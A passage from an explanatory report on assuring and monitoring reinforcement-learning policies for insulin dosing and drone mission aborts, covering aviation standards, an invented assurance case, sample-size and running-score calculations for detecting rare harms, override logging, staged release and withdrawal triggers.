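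Two industry standards cover some of the detail. A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aviation. The group appeared on the programme of a conference held by EASA (2025). Drafts limited the first edition to supervised learning with a model fixed before use, which excludes RL. ASTM's F3269 describes how to surround a complex function with a monitor and a trusted backup, the arrangement behind a run-time guard.

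| Text | Policies learned by RL | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's 2025 rule proposal | Left out for now | Left out for now |
| EASA concept paper, draft third issue | Covered | Not mentioned in EASA's announcement |
| FAA roadmap | Left open | Treated separately from fixed AI |
| SAE and EUROCAE drafts | Left out | Left out |
| ASTM F3269 | Can serve as the complex function | Possible in principle, if the monitor and backup stay fixed |

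Developers can freeze a policy so that it does not learn in service. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that learns in a simulator, then runs on live traffic data with its policy fixed and without communicating directly with pilots. A similar arrangement for a mission-abort policy would let an operator log the policy's recommendations before allowing it to turn a drone round.

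### An assurance case for an insulin policy

Whichever rules apply, the developer has to connect the evidence to a claim. In the earlier insulin example, the top claim was that the policy's advice causes dangerously low glucose (below 40 mg/dL) no more often than current practice does. The claim was limited to adults on an insulin infusion in one named unit, where a nurse can override the policy. The outline follows the six stages that Imrie and colleagues use to adapt the AMLAS method to RL, and its contents are invented.

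| Stage | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The case describes the unit as it really works | Observation of shifts, staffing, glucose meters and pumps, and a list of excluded patients |
| Safety requirements | Meeting the numerical limits keeps dangerous lows at or below their present rate | Hazard analysis by nurses and diabetes specialists, such as no increase in insulin below 100 mg/dL |
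| Data | The records represent today's patients and what nurses knew at each decision | Timing checks, comparison with recent admissions, and interviews about unrecorded reasons for doses |
| Training | The policy's advice does not depend on arbitrary settings | Agreement between policies from repeated training runs |
| Verification | The policy meets every requirement in cases its developers have not seen | A separate team's simulator tests, off-policy estimates with effective sample sizes, and a proof for readings below 70 |
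| Deployment | The policy stays safe with real delays, pumps and nurses | Silent run, patient trial, and tests of the guard and alarms |

The assurance case also needs to record what evidence would count against each sub-claim. For the data stage, a nurse might explain that staff give less insulin when a patient is about to leave for a scan, a reason missing from the records. The developer would then have to add the planned scan to the state, exclude those decisions or narrow the top claim.

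The sub-claim about safety requirements is the weakest. Tests can show that the policy respects its limits, but those limits may not be enough to control how often patients have dangerous lows, which is the subject of the top claim. A trial could avoid the problem of unrecorded reasons by randomising patients, but it would still be too small to measure the rate of a rare event reliably. If dangerous lows affect 1 patient in 1,000 under current practice, a trial that gave the policy to 300 patients would have a 74% chance of recording none at that rate and a 55% chance at double the rate.

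Before release, the developer should make a smaller claim, for instance that the policy meets its dose limits and does not increase the time patients spend below 70 mg/dL by more than a stated margin. The claim about dangerously low glucose would remain provisional until monitoring had covered enough patients.

### How many uses it takes to detect a doubling

Suppose the harm normally affects 1 patient in 1,000 and the hospital wants to know whether the policy has doubled that rate. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling.

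When harms are rare, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number. Among 9,100 patients, the expected number of harms is 9.1 at the normal rate and 18.2 at the doubled rate. If the hospital raises the alarm at 15 or more harms, the chance of a false alarm is about 4.5% and the chance of detecting the doubling is just over 80%. With noticeably fewer patients, no cut-off gives both a false-alarm rate this low and a detection rate this high.

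A unit that treats 300 such patients a year would need 30 years. Thirty similar units could finish in one year if they used the same version of the policy and counted harms the same way. The calculation also assumes that the hospitals know the normal rate exactly. If they had to estimate it from a comparison group treated at the same time, they would need about 18,500 patients in each group.

If the rate of harm doubled, about nine more patients than expected would be harmed by the time the test was complete. For a harm ten times rarer, the hospitals would need 91,000 patients to detect a doubling, and there would still be about nine extra harms. For aircraft, detecting a doubling from the earlier figure of 4.5 accidents per 100,000 flying hours would take about 200,000 hours.

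Waiting for one test at the end would be a poor way to protect patients, but repeating an ordinary test every month creates false alarms. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. A running score avoids this. After each patient, the hospital updates the score S:

S = max(0, S + 0.693h − 0.001)

where h is 1 if the patient was harmed and 0 otherwise. The 0.693 is ln 2, because each harm is twice as likely if the rate has doubled, and the 0.001 is the increase in the expected number of harms per patient. Six harms close together bring the score to about 4.2. With an alarm at 4, the score would take roughly 8,400 patients on average to detect a doubling from the start, and would give a false alarm about once in 200,000 patients. Its main advantage is that a much larger rise, such as a tenfold one, sets off the alarm far sooner.

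Hospitals can also count a more common warning sign, such as a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL. If 5% of patients normally have one, fewer than 200 patients are enough to detect a rise to 10% with the same error rates. But a policy could increase severe lows without changing the number of mild ones, so hospitals still need to count serious harms.

### Watching for change

Patients and equipment can change while the policy stays the same. A hospital might start taking more patients with kidney failure, in whom insulin lasts longer, or buy a glucose meter that reads slightly higher. The monitoring team should compare current inputs with the training data every week and look at results in each important group, since results can worsen for a minority of patients while the average stays stable.

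A policy trained on new drones may abort too late on older ones if defective drones fail more often as they age. In the earlier abort example, doubling the failure rate of a defective drone lowered the belief at which it should turn back from 0.37 to 0.24. The operator can check the beliefs by inspecting drones after they land. Of 100 drones that turned back at a belief near 0.50, about 50 should have a defect. If inspectors find only 20, the beliefs are too high because of an error in the sensor or the model. The operator should also inspect some drones that completed their missions, to find defects that did not trigger an abort.

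#### When the policy changes the practice

The policy can also change the care that produces its future training data. In the randomised trial of the insulin adviser iNCDSS, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. At that rate, 10,000 decisions would include only about 105 in which the patient received a different dose. Developers would then have little data on other doses with which to evaluate a new policy, and a policy retrained on these records would mostly learn to copy the old one.

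Staff may also measure glucose less often because they trust the advice, so fewer low readings are recorded even if low glucose is just as common. The monitoring team should therefore track the number of measurements as well as their results. The FDA also lists overreliance and loss of skill among the hazards of automation. Nurses need to remain able to adjust insulin without the policy, because the hospital may have to switch it off.

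#### Recording overrides

The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log mode changes, staff inputs and the number of times clinicians intervene. For an advisory policy, each record should include the input values at the time of the recommendation, the software version, the recommended dose, the dose given and the reason for any difference.

A rising override rate may mean that the advice has got worse or that new staff do not trust it. A rate close to zero can be equally worrying, because staff may have stopped checking the advice. Comparing patients' outcomes would not show which explanation is right, because of confounding. Reviewers would do better to read a sample of followed and overridden advice without knowing the outcomes.

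### Staged release and withdrawal

A developer can limit the number of people at risk by releasing the policy in stages. For example, if an AI system prescribes acne creams, a physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after the system issues them for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

This plan is good at finding common errors. An error that affects 1 patient in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients, when a physician can still stop it. An error that affects 1 in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing by then and a 39% chance by the 500th patient. Those odds may be acceptable for acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but insulin needs larger stages and permanent checks.

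| Invented stages for the insulin policy | Checks | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, one unit | A nurse and a doctor approve every rate | The team can explain every override and guard intervention |
| Next 900 patients, three units | A nurse approves every rate, and a doctor reviews them daily | Readings below 70 mg/dL have clearly not doubled |
| Up to 9,100 patients, many units | A nurse approves every rate, and doctors review low readings, overrides and a random sample | The running score for dangerous lows has not reached 4 |

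The nurse keeps approving each rate because the assurance case depends on this check. Removing it would turn an advisory system into a closed-loop device and require a new assurance case.

An abort policy should begin as advice to a remote pilot, on flights over empty land with plenty of spare energy. When deciding whether to move beyond this stage, the operator should count defects rather than flights. If a defect develops on 2% of flights, only about 20 in 1,000 flights will test the decision to turn back. The operator could add harmless simulated faults to some flights to get more of these tests.

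The hospital or operator should fix the grounds for withdrawal before release, when nobody has a result to defend. The following triggers are examples.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The guard lets through an action it should have blocked | Suspend the policy everywhere at once |
| A drone crashes after the policy advised continuing | Suspend the policy on that type of drone and investigate |
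| The running score for serious harm reaches its limit | Return to the previous dosing protocol or abort rule |
| The glucose meter, record system, battery or route changes | Run the policy silently until the team has retested it |
| The override rate doubles, or falls almost to zero | Review a sample of decisions within a week |

Someone on site, such as the senior nurse or flight supervisor, needs the authority to suspend the policy without asking the developer. Staff should also rehearse the switch to working without it. They may need the policy's history to understand why an insulin infusion is running at its current rate, and a drone that loses its abort policy in mid-flight still needs a rule for returning to base.
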